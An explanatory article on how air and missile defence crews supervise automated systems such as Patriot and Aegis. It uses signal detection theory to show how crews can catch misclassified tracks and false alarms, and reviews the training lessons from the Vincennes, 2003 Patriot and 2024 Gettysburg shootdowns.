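# Training air and missile defence crews to catch misclassified targets and false alarms

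## Automated air defence and the errors its crews must catch

Air and missile defence systems combine radars, computers and interceptor missiles to find aircraft and missiles, identify the threats and shoot them down. Two of the best known are Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, and Aegis, which US Navy cruisers and destroyers carry. Both can detect, classify and engage a target with little human input, largely because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to do the work by hand. Crews still staff the consoles, and one of their duties is to notice when the computer is wrong, for instance when it has labelled a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

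The crew and the computer both work with tracks, which are the system's running records of each detected object's position, speed and assigned label. The label largely determines how the system and the crew treat the object. A wrong label can get a friendly pilot killed or let a missile reach the site the battery defends.

### The crew

A Patriot battery controls its air battle from a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes its crew of three: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a network switch operator, who handles communications. Only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automation. The officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft. According to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), the officer also authorises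 fire, and an enlisted fire control operator then launches the missile.

The crew shares the decision to engage with higher levels of command. At the battalion, a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several batteries from a similar cabin called the information and coordination central. Commanders above them can authorise engagements, and Army doctrine calls this whole chain of command the kill chain. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, reported in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot.

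### From radar echo to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, the engagement itself, and an assessment of the result. To illustrate who does what, suppose a friendly fighter returns from a strike at dusk and descends towards an airfield that a Patriot battery defends.

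A Patriot battery's radar detects targets without anyone working at the radar itself. Its antenna stays still while a computer steers the beam electronically across one sector of the sky. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), which predates several upgrades of the system, operators in the control station switch the transmitter on and off and can turn the radar to change which sector it covers.

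The computer builds a track from successive detections, and the crew can read the object's speed, height and direction from it. An operator who knows how aircraft and missiles move can compare that motion with the label that appears next.

The computer classifies an object from what the radar measures, and it could misclassify a fighter in a fast, steep descent as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Hawley writes that, since two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, Army instructors have taught trainees how to query the system for evidence for or against its classifications.

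Identification determines whose side an object is on. The 1987 manual lists six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Patriot has an automatic and a manual identification mode, so the label may come from the computer or from the operators. Army doctrine does not cleanly separate identification from classification, since it counts nationality among the features that classification covers. The distinction is still worth keeping in training, because errors about what an object is require different checks from errors about whose side it is on.

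The system then estimates what the object threatens and when it will arrive, ranks the targets and pairs them with launchers. The friendly fighter ranks as a high threat because its path ends at the airfield that the battery defends. The crew can add information that the radar can't provide, such as word from headquarters that a strike group is returning. In Hawley's diagram of the Patriot decision cycle, people contribute mainly by applying such outside information and the rules of engagement after the radar has detected and classified an object and before anyone fires.

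Crews may have as little as 30 seconds to make a decision, according to a tactical control officer quoted in White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an undated US Air Force feature. The officer said that crews rely heavily on higher echelons to prevent shots at friendly aircraft or spurious tracks. After launch, the crew can still abort the missile in flight. If nobody does, the last step is to assess whether it hit and whether to fire again.

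### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment at the radar transmits a coded radio challenge, and a radio aboard a friendly aircraft, called a transponder, automatically returns the right code. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* classes this as cooperative identification. Non-cooperative methods need nothing from the aircraft.

A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not have the code. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and a civil airliner carries no military code at all. The receiver on the ground can also fail. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* leaves open whether the transponder or the battery's receiver failed before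 a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

The weight a crew should give a missing IFF reply also depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. Brookings cites a count by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, covering the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. In that time there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If one sortie in a thousand had flown without working IFF (an invented rate), 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply. Crews that treated each of them as hostile would have endangered more than four friendly flights for every missile attack.

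The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) records that in November 2001, before that war, a joint requirements council told the American services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF then in use. In its report for 2018, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, listed better combat identification and improvements to the newer Mode 5 among the aims of a Patriot software upgrade. Better equipment should make missing replies rarer, but a missing reply still won't prove that an aircraft is hostile. The label "unknown" exists for aircraft about which there is so little evidence.

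### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot detects, tracks and labels targets but does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A distracted crew may therefore let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system shoot at a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s, whose engagement logic Patriot's designers adapted. Safeguard was meant to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where mistakes of classification and identification are much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic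 mode. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is close to all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement while the rest of it runs automatically. They have one crude control in the launchers, which can be put on standby so that the system stays in automatic mode without firing, but an operator who returns them to ready has in effect released the shot.

Current practice depends on the type of target. An Army manual quoted by Brookings allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where the machine detects and tracks targets but a person decides whether to fire. For ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose either mode, and engagements are typically automatic. The manual-mode rule protects friendly aircraft as long as the computer classifies them correctly. If it classifies a returning friendly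 fighter as an anti-radiation missile, the fighter may lose that protection.

### What the machine can get wrong

A false track is a track for an object that does not exist. For example, interference from a neighbouring radar can make a ballistic missile appear on the battery's display above an empty stretch of desert. Jamming and spoofing can also corrupt the air picture. Crews can test a suspect track by checking whether an independent sensor has detected anything in the same place.

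A misclassification occurs when the system assigns a real object to the wrong class, such as labelling the descending fighter an anti-radiation missile. A second radar may confirm that the object is there, but that does not help the crew catch the error. They have to check whether the object's speed, height and path fit the assigned class.

In a misidentification, the system assigns a real object to the wrong side. For example, it might correctly recognise a friendly transport with a dead transponder as an aircraft but label it hostile. The aircraft's motion may show nothing unusual, so the crew needs to know which friendly flights are due.

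All of these errors can produce a false alarm, which is any machine warning of a threat that is not there. A machine miss is a real threat that the system fails to report or labels harmless. According to the U.S. Army, modern cruise missiles are the hardest air targets to detect and can fly less than 50 metres above the ground. Suppose one approaches along a valley outside the radar's sector, and no track appears. The crew has nothing on the display to check, and will learn of the missile only if a warning comes from elsewhere.

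### Accepting or rejecting the label

Whatever the type of error, the machine's label is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. A missing track counts here as a label of "no threat".

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct acceptance: the crew engages a real missile, or leaves a correctly labelled friend alone | Wrong override: the crew dismisses a real missile as a false track |
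| Machine is wrong | Uncaught error: the crew fires on a friend labelled as a missile, or trusts an empty display while a missile approaches | Caught error: the crew holds fire on the mislabelled friend, or acts on an outside warning |

The two columns have to be read together, because a crew could catch every error by rejecting every label, which would let real missiles through, or avoid every wrong override by accepting every label, which would catch no errors. An exercise that counts only caught errors could therefore reward crews for simply distrusting the machine. A fair assessment has to separate sensitivity (how well an operator tells wrong labels from right ones) from the criterion (how much evidence the operator demands before rejecting a label).

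### Supervising a machine

Psychologists call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. Drzymala and colleagues widen the idea for air defence to include setting up the system to suit the mission and adapting it when conditions change. The job depends on situational awareness, which they define, following the psychologist Mica Endsley, as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. For the returning fighter, that would mean seeing the track, recognising it as part of the strike group and expecting it to slow down for landing.

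It also takes vigilance, the ability to stay attentive for a long period and notice a change. Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, and for most of that time nothing happens. Hawley quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Two habits, complacency and automation bias, make the minute of panic more dangerous. Complacency means checking an automated function less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels may stop comparing them with speed and height. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or its lack of an alert, without checking other evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator acts on wrong machine advice, for example by authorising a shot at the mislabelled fighter. It can also lead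 to an omission error, in which the operator fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a crew hears by radio of a low-flying missile and does nothing because no track has appeared. The two errors are harder to separate in automatic mode, where an operator can go along with wrong advice by doing nothing.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but this leaves open whether some kinds of training make the resulting errors rarer.

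Armies keep an operator at the console to correct the computer, but most of what the operator knows about the sky comes from that computer. It determines which radar echoes become tracks and labels them before the crew sees them. If it classifies a fighter as a missile, the crew's display shows a missile. Evidence against the label has to come from details of the track that do not fit it, or from outside the battery. A second station that displays the same shared track adds no independent evidence. A crew that does not know where to look for evidence of an error, or has no time to look, can only accept the computer's label. Hawley concludes from 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

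## Detection theory and what it predicts about training

An operator who checks a machine's labels must judge them from uncertain evidence. A fighter in a steep descent moves somewhat like a missile, and a correctly labelled missile can look odd on the display for a few seconds. Signal detection theory describes such decisions mathematically. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, and psychologists adapted it to human observers in the 1950s. It provides a way to measure an operator's sensitivity and criterion separately.

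### Sensitivity and criterion

In detection theory, an observer tries to detect a "signal". For the radar, the signal is a missile. For the operator checking the radar's computer, it is a wrong label. Suppose she weighs everything she knows about a track and forms an overall impression of how suspicious its label looks. Wrong labels look more suspicious on average, but some right labels look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The theory therefore represents right and wrong labels as two overlapping bell curves, usually of equal width, on a single scale of suspicion. The operator sets a cut-off on that scale and rejects any label that looks more suspicious.

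Her decisions yield two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong labels that she rejects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of correct labels that she rejects. Sensitivity and criterion follow from them:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(wrong-override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(31%) is about −0.5, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas work for any observer that accepts or rejects things, and *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (2023) applies them to bees.

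Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. An operator with a d' of 0 is guessing. If shown one right and one wrong label side by side, an operator with a d' of 1 would pick out the wrong one about 76% of the time, and an operator with a d' of 2 would do so about 92% of the time. A criterion of 0 is neutral and lies halfway between the peaks. An operator with a negative criterion rejects labels on weaker evidence than a neutral operator would, and one with a positive criterion needs stronger evidence.

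### A worked example

In an invented example, a battery's computer processes 10,000 tracks during a quiet period, 20 of them hostile. It flags 19 of the 20 as threats, along with 50 harmless tracks. It has labelled 99.5% of the tracks correctly, yet only 19 of its 69 warnings, about 28%, are true. The computer is still a good detector, and its own d', with hostile tracks as the signal, is about 4.2. Most of its warnings are false because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1, so an error rate of only about 0.5% among them produces more warnings than the real threats do.

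The operator has to sort the 69 warnings. With a d' of 1 and a neutral criterion, her hit rate is 69% and her wrong-override rate is 31%, so she catches about 35 of the 50 false warnings and wrongly rejects about 6 of the 19 real threats.

Two training programmes are meant to improve on this. In the first, she hears stories of past accidents and is urged to question the machine, which lowers her criterion to −0.5 without making her any better at reading a track. In the second, she learns how aircraft and missiles move and where to look for contrary evidence, which raises her d' to 2.

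| Operator | d' | Criterion | False warnings caught (of 50) | Real threats rejected (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| After training in suspicion | 1 | −0.5 | 42 | 9 or 10 |
| After training in discrimination | 2 | 0 | 42 | 3 |

Both programmes could truthfully report that the share of machine errors caught rose from 69% to 84%. But after the first, she also dismisses over 50% more real missiles than before, while after the second she dismisses half as many. A training programme therefore has to report both error rates.

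Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, find a similar gap in research on vigilance. Psychologists have long known that people watching for rare events detect fewer of them over time, and have often blamed failing attention. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people would also detect fewer if they became more reluctant to respond. The same ambiguity would arise if a Patriot crew caught fewer bad labels in the tenth hour of a shift than in the first. If the crew also overrode fewer correct labels, it might only have become more willing to accept labels. If it overrode more of them, it would be getting worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

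### How costs and attack rates set the best criterion

An operator with a given d' can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Which criterion is best therefore depends on what each error costs and on how many of the machine's warnings are false. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the calculation. For each possible criterion, they multiply the probability of each of the four outcomes by its value and add the results. The best criterion is the one with the highest total. For two bell curves of equal width, that works out as:

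best criterion = (1/d') × ln[(true warnings ÷ false warnings) × (cost of a missed threat ÷ cost of a wrong shot)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and each cost is the loss compared with having decided correctly.

In the quiet period there are 19 true warnings and 50 false ones. If a missed missile and a wrong shot were equally bad, the best criterion for an operator with a d' of 1 would be −0.97. She would catch 46 or 47 of the false warnings, but she would also reject 13 of the 19 real threats, which few commanders would accept. The neutral criterion is best only if a missed missile is about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong shot.

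Even the best criterion cannot make a weak operator safe. If a missed missile is ten times as harmful, the best criterion is +1.34. She then rejects fewer than one real threat on average but catches only about 10 of the 50 false warnings, and the battery may fire on the other 40. With a d' of 2 and the same weighting, she would reject about one real threat and catch more than 30 false warnings.

Some wrong shots also do more harm than others. A missile fired at a false track wastes an interceptor, but one fired at a mislabelled friendly fighter may kill its pilot. An operator should therefore need less evidence to reject a warning about a track on a busy return route for friendly aircraft than about one over empty desert, even when both warnings are equally likely to be false.

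A heavy attack changes the calculation again. Suppose 200 of the next 10,000 tracks are hostile and the machine's error rates stay the same. It now flags 190 real threats and about 49 harmless tracks, so about 80% of its warnings are true. With a d' of 1 and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best criterion moves from −0.97 to +1.35. An operator who kept a neutral criterion would reject about 59 real missiles to catch 34 false warnings. Operators used to a quiet deployment, where most warnings are false, could therefore be dangerously quick to reject warnings on the first night of a war, while those used to bombardment could trust warnings too readily once friendly aircraft fill the sky.

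The same reasoning applies to exercises. If half of the labels in every exercise are wrong, trainees may learn to reject labels about half the time, a criterion that would suit the exercise much better than the battlefield. Lynn and colleagues report that people in detection experiments don't easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs they face, so instructors can't count on trainees to correct for the difference. The researchers also suggest that different attitudes to risk may explain part of the variation between individuals. Two equally skilled operators could then handle the same warning differently unless someone had told them how their commander weighs a missed missile against a wrong shot.

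### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

The machine warned about 69 tracks and stayed silent about the other 9,931, one of which is hostile. Psychologists call acting on a machine's warnings "compliance" and not acting when it is silent "reliance". An operator needs a different criterion for each, because only 28% of the warnings are correct, while 99.99% of the tracks without a warning are harmless. If she applied her neutral criterion to the silent tracks, she would challenge more than 3,000 harmless ones for a 69% chance of finding the single threat. She can reasonably trust the machine's silence unless she has very strong evidence against it, such as a report from another sensor. Training against omission errors should concentrate on recognising and acting on such evidence, because general wariness would give the crew too many needless checks.

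In principle, an operator's compliance should depend only on how often warnings are correct, and her reliance only on how often the absence of a warning is correct. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether people keep the two separate. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers, as a stand-in for tasks like screening luggage. In two of the four blocks of trials, a red or green cue before each grid showed whether a computer had judged that it contained a 3. The researchers varied how often the red and green cues were correct. They measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted the student's criterion for reporting a 3, compared with the blocks without cues.

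The accuracy of the red cues affected how the students responded to green cues, but the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how they responded to red ones. The students relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but disregarded them when only 75% of the red cues were right, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. People who receive too many false warnings may therefore also stop trusting the machine when it gives no warning.

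Students with cues also did worse than they would have by following the cues every time. In the groups with the more accurate cues, doing so would have given a d' of 3.03, but the students reached 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. They overrode good advice too often, even though they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Operators therefore do not always trust machines too much, and training that makes them more suspicious can worsen the performance of those who already override too often.

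In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do two tasks at once, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no help with the gauge, some had a perfect voice alarm, and others had an alarm that was right on only 60% of trials. The unreliable alarm's errors were all false warnings for one group and all misses for another, and the students knew beforehand which kind to expect.

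False warnings did more damage. Students whose alarm gave false warnings took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to true warnings more slowly, or not at all, after repeated false ones. These students' d' on the gauge task was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose alarm missed faults and 3.03 for those who had no alarm. They also did worse with the joystick while their alarm was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge even though silence always meant there was no fault. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. According to Dixon and colleagues, it also found that frequent false warnings drew attention towards the raw data and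 away from other tasks.

The joystick experiment also provides figures for the decision that concerns air defence, which is whether to override a warning. The students agreed with 35% of the false warnings and 93% of the true ones. If "the warning is wrong" is treated as the signal, their hit rate was 65% and their wrong-override rate was 7%. These rates give a d' of roughly 1.9 and a criterion of about +0.5 (calculated here from group averages, so only approximate). The students had not begun to dismiss warnings indiscriminately. Their caution mainly took up time and attention, both of which are scarce in a control station.

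The participants were students doing simple tasks, and their alarm was right on only 60% of trials, while the computer in the example labels 99.5% of tracks correctly. But 56% of the warnings in the experiment were true, compared with only 28% in the example. If that proportion causes the cry-wolf effect, crews could suffer from it even with a very accurate machine. Exercises full of false warnings might also produce it, leaving trainees slower but no more discerning.

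### Situation-specific trust

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, say that operators must avoid both "blind faith and wholesale mistrust" in automation. They draw on the idea of situation-specific trust, which Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed in 1997. Automation may work very reliably in some conditions and poorly in others. An operator who has learned to recognise the conditions in which it errs can trust it in the rest.

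Detection theory shows how much this knowledge could help. Suppose that 40 of the 50 false warnings, but only 4 of the 19 true ones, occur while a neighbouring radar is causing interference. Then 9% of warnings are true during interference and 60% are true at other times. An operator with a d' of 1 who knows this can use a criterion of −0.5 during interference and +0.5 the rest of the time. She will catch about 39 false warnings and reject about 4 real threats, compared with 35 and 6 under a single neutral criterion. Both error rates fall, although she reads each track no better than before. Scored over all 69 warnings, her d' rises to about 1.5.

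She does better only if the pattern she has learned is correct. An operator who learned it backwards, and so trusted warnings during interference and doubted the others, would catch about 28 false warnings and reject 8 real threats, which is worse than if she had been taught no pattern. Patterns can also go out of date when engineers change the software or a unit moves next to different radars. An enemy who learned that crews discount warnings during interference could choose to attack then.

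Drawing on a 2004 review by Lee and See, Hawley and colleagues say such training should cover how reliable the system is, which mechanisms make it fail, and how the circumstances of use trigger those mechanisms. A trainee who hears only that the system is 99.5% accurate will badly misjudge a warning that has a 28% chance of being true. She needs to know how often the system is right when it gives a warning and how often it is right when it doesn't, preferably with separate figures for different conditions.

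That information could come from the extensive tests Hawley and colleagues call for, which would push the system to the limits of what it can do. They also want developers to be "brutally honest" about the results. They doubt whether even well-prepared operators could make the decisions that situation-specific trust demands, and call for much more research on it. Their doubt is reasonable because a real crew may face several overlapping conditions and have seconds to work out which apply, whereas the operator in the example knew one condition and two criteria.

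### Where the theory fits badly

The formulas need many decisions to give a reliable result, but air defence exercises produce few. Suppose a crew faces 4 wrong labels and 20 right ones, catches 3 of the wrong ones and overrides 2 of the right ones. Its d' is 1.96. With one catch fewer, it would have been 1.28. With one more, the hit rate would be 100%, which makes z infinite. Dixon and colleagues dealt with perfect scores by assuming half an error, which here would give a d' of 2.43. A single decision can therefore make a crew look mediocre or excellent, so an assessor would have to combine results from many exercises or crews. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when people hardly ever respond wrongly to begin with, a loss of sensitivity can't be distinguished from a more cautious criterion. The same problem arises when a crew never overrides a correct label in an exercise.

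The theory also describes a single observer, but Patriot crews decide together, and how they combine their opinions changes the result. Suppose two operators, each with a d' of 1 and a neutral criterion, judge the 69 warnings independently. If the crew rejects a warning when either operator objects, it catches 45 false warnings and rejects 10 real threats. If both must object, it catches 24 and rejects 2. The choice of rule greatly changes the crew's criterion without changing either operator's. The calculation leaves out how people influence each other, for example when an assistant keeps quiet because the officer sounds certain. Hawley and colleagues stress that a crew is more than the sum of its members and needs time working together, which is a reason to score crews as well as individuals.

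Two operators at neighbouring consoles are not really independent either. If two operators, each with a d' of 1, had separate evidence and pooled it perfectly, their joint d' would be 1.41. If the errors in their evidence had a correlation of 0.8, as might happen when both read the same track, their joint d' would be only 1.05.

It is also unclear how response time fits into the theory, as Skinner and Giesbrecht acknowledge. Under the formulas, a bad label counts as caught whether the operator rejects it after 5 seconds or 50, but after 50 seconds the interceptor may already have reached the friendly aircraft.

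The operator's evidence is also correlated with the machine's, because both depend largely on the same radar returns. Her d' could therefore be much lower for the machine's real mistakes than for errors an instructor plants by relabelling an ordinary track, since the track's speed and height plainly contradict a planted label but may not contradict one the machine got wrong.

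## What accident investigations found about crew training

Accidents show how crews handle errors that aren't part of an exercise. After a shootdown, investigators can compare the computer's recordings with what the crew remember and examine how the crew had trained. They have done this for an airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988, two friendly aircraft that Patriot units shot down in 2003, and a US Navy jet that another cruiser shot down in 2024. The crews made different mistakes, and in 1988 the computer had the right data.

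### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Analysts used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what most of the consoles displayed and which buttons their operators pressed.

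Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. It showed the aircraft climbing steadily, with its speed levelling off at about 380 knots. It recorded IFF replies only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The computer never classified the aircraft as a fighter, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis was not built to identify aircraft types. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order for aircraft leaving Iran, and the crew then made two mistakes.

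About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty traced this to a separate IFF terminal, which accepted replies only from a zone that operators had to move by hand. The supervisor left the zone over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. From then on, most of the air defence team believed they were tracking an F-14.

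The second mistake concerned altitude. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began announcing over the internal circuit that it was descending, and was shouting towards the end, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the display, or called out falling ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The captain's adviser on air threats had the correct figures on the console in front of him but did not look at them because, he told the inquiry, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

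*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes another possible cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number when it matched its own track with one from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who called up the old number would have received details of a descending aircraft. Fogarty had concluded that no mix-up of tracks occurred on the data link between the ships. But his timeline records that an operator called up the old number for five seconds, about two minutes before the captain fired, when the track with that number had a speed of 448 knots. Crew members later remembered speeds of 445 to 450 knots for the airliner, which never flew that fast before the missiles hit it. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the system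 contributed to the error by reassigning a number without alerting the people who were using it.

The crew had evidence that the aircraft was civilian. It was inside an air corridor 20 miles wide, and the ship detected no fighter radar. The identification supervisor also consulted a timetable of commercial flights. But the flight was 27 minutes late and more than three miles from the centre of the corridor, where the captain expected airliners to be. It also did not answer repeated radio warnings, which did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement continued.

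The Sides, 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. The ship's operators watched the same aircraft climb, and one of them judged from its IFF reply that it was an airliner. The captain decided it was no threat. Their decision was easier because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at the ship, but they showed that a crew could read the evidence correctly in the time available.

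Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision.

Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, and the ship held the Navy's highest readiness rating. However, the ship deployed at five days' notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. In an exercise off the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic, but they relied mainly on encrypted Mode 4 IFF, which cannot distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner because neither will send a valid reply. The ship's air defence coordinator had qualified only through on-the-job training, and he pressed the wrong button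 five times before he selected the missile.

Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners near simulated attackers and send civil IFF codes. He also asked the Navy to review how it trained IFF operators. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci publicly promised modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy later funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

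The senior officers disagreed about how much the two mistakes mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on him and would not answer. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. If Crowe was right, teaching the crew to read the display better would not have saved the airliner, and only a captain who demanded more evidence of hostility would have held fire. If Crist or Fogarty was right, a glance at the altitude figures could have prevented the shooting. None of the three accounts supports teaching crews to distrust the computer in general, since this crew trusted their colleagues over a correct display.

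### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's computer misclassified friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine of these destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents because he includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

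On 23 March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to the operation or on identifying false alarms.

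Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Developers had not corrected the fault, and instructors did not teach operators about it. A crew who knew about it would have had a specific reason to doubt an anti-radiation missile label on a track that might be a returning aircraft.

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, to allow a second look before any shot. Early in April, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close to one another could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to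 prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

The director had either forgotten or never known what the order would do in that mode. Practice with the new standby arrangement might have prevented this mistake, but better judgement of tracks would not have. The false track would also have been hard to check, because the crew could have taken another sensor's report of a real aircraft in roughly the same place as confirmation of the missile.

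An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, but Hawley quotes several phrases from them. The investigators criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley explains that units taught air battle operations much as they taught equipment setup, as a sequence of steps to master. Evaluators scored crews on the same routines, so crews and commanders took good scores as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and Patriot's culture encouraged crews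 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

In that culture, crews learned to demand a great deal of evidence before rejecting a warning. Detection theory calls this threshold a criterion. The drills did little to improve crews' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell real threats from false ones. The criterion had some justification, since the same training produced nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and a more hesitant crew might have let one through. Drills are also useful, as the fumbling with buttons on the Vincennes shows, but the board complained that crews had practised little else.

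The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance separately, recommended more operator control over engagements and training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Leaving the surprises out of the briefing matters because a trainee who expects a fault can look for it, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no warning. The training recommendation was an expert judgement made after two accidents, and the board did not compare crews trained this way with other crews.

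### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. The carrier group had been striking Houthi forces in Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page command investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. The crew of the first jet ejected and escaped serious harm. The second crew stayed in their aircraft, although investigators thought they too would have been justified in ejecting (Breaking Defense, 2025).

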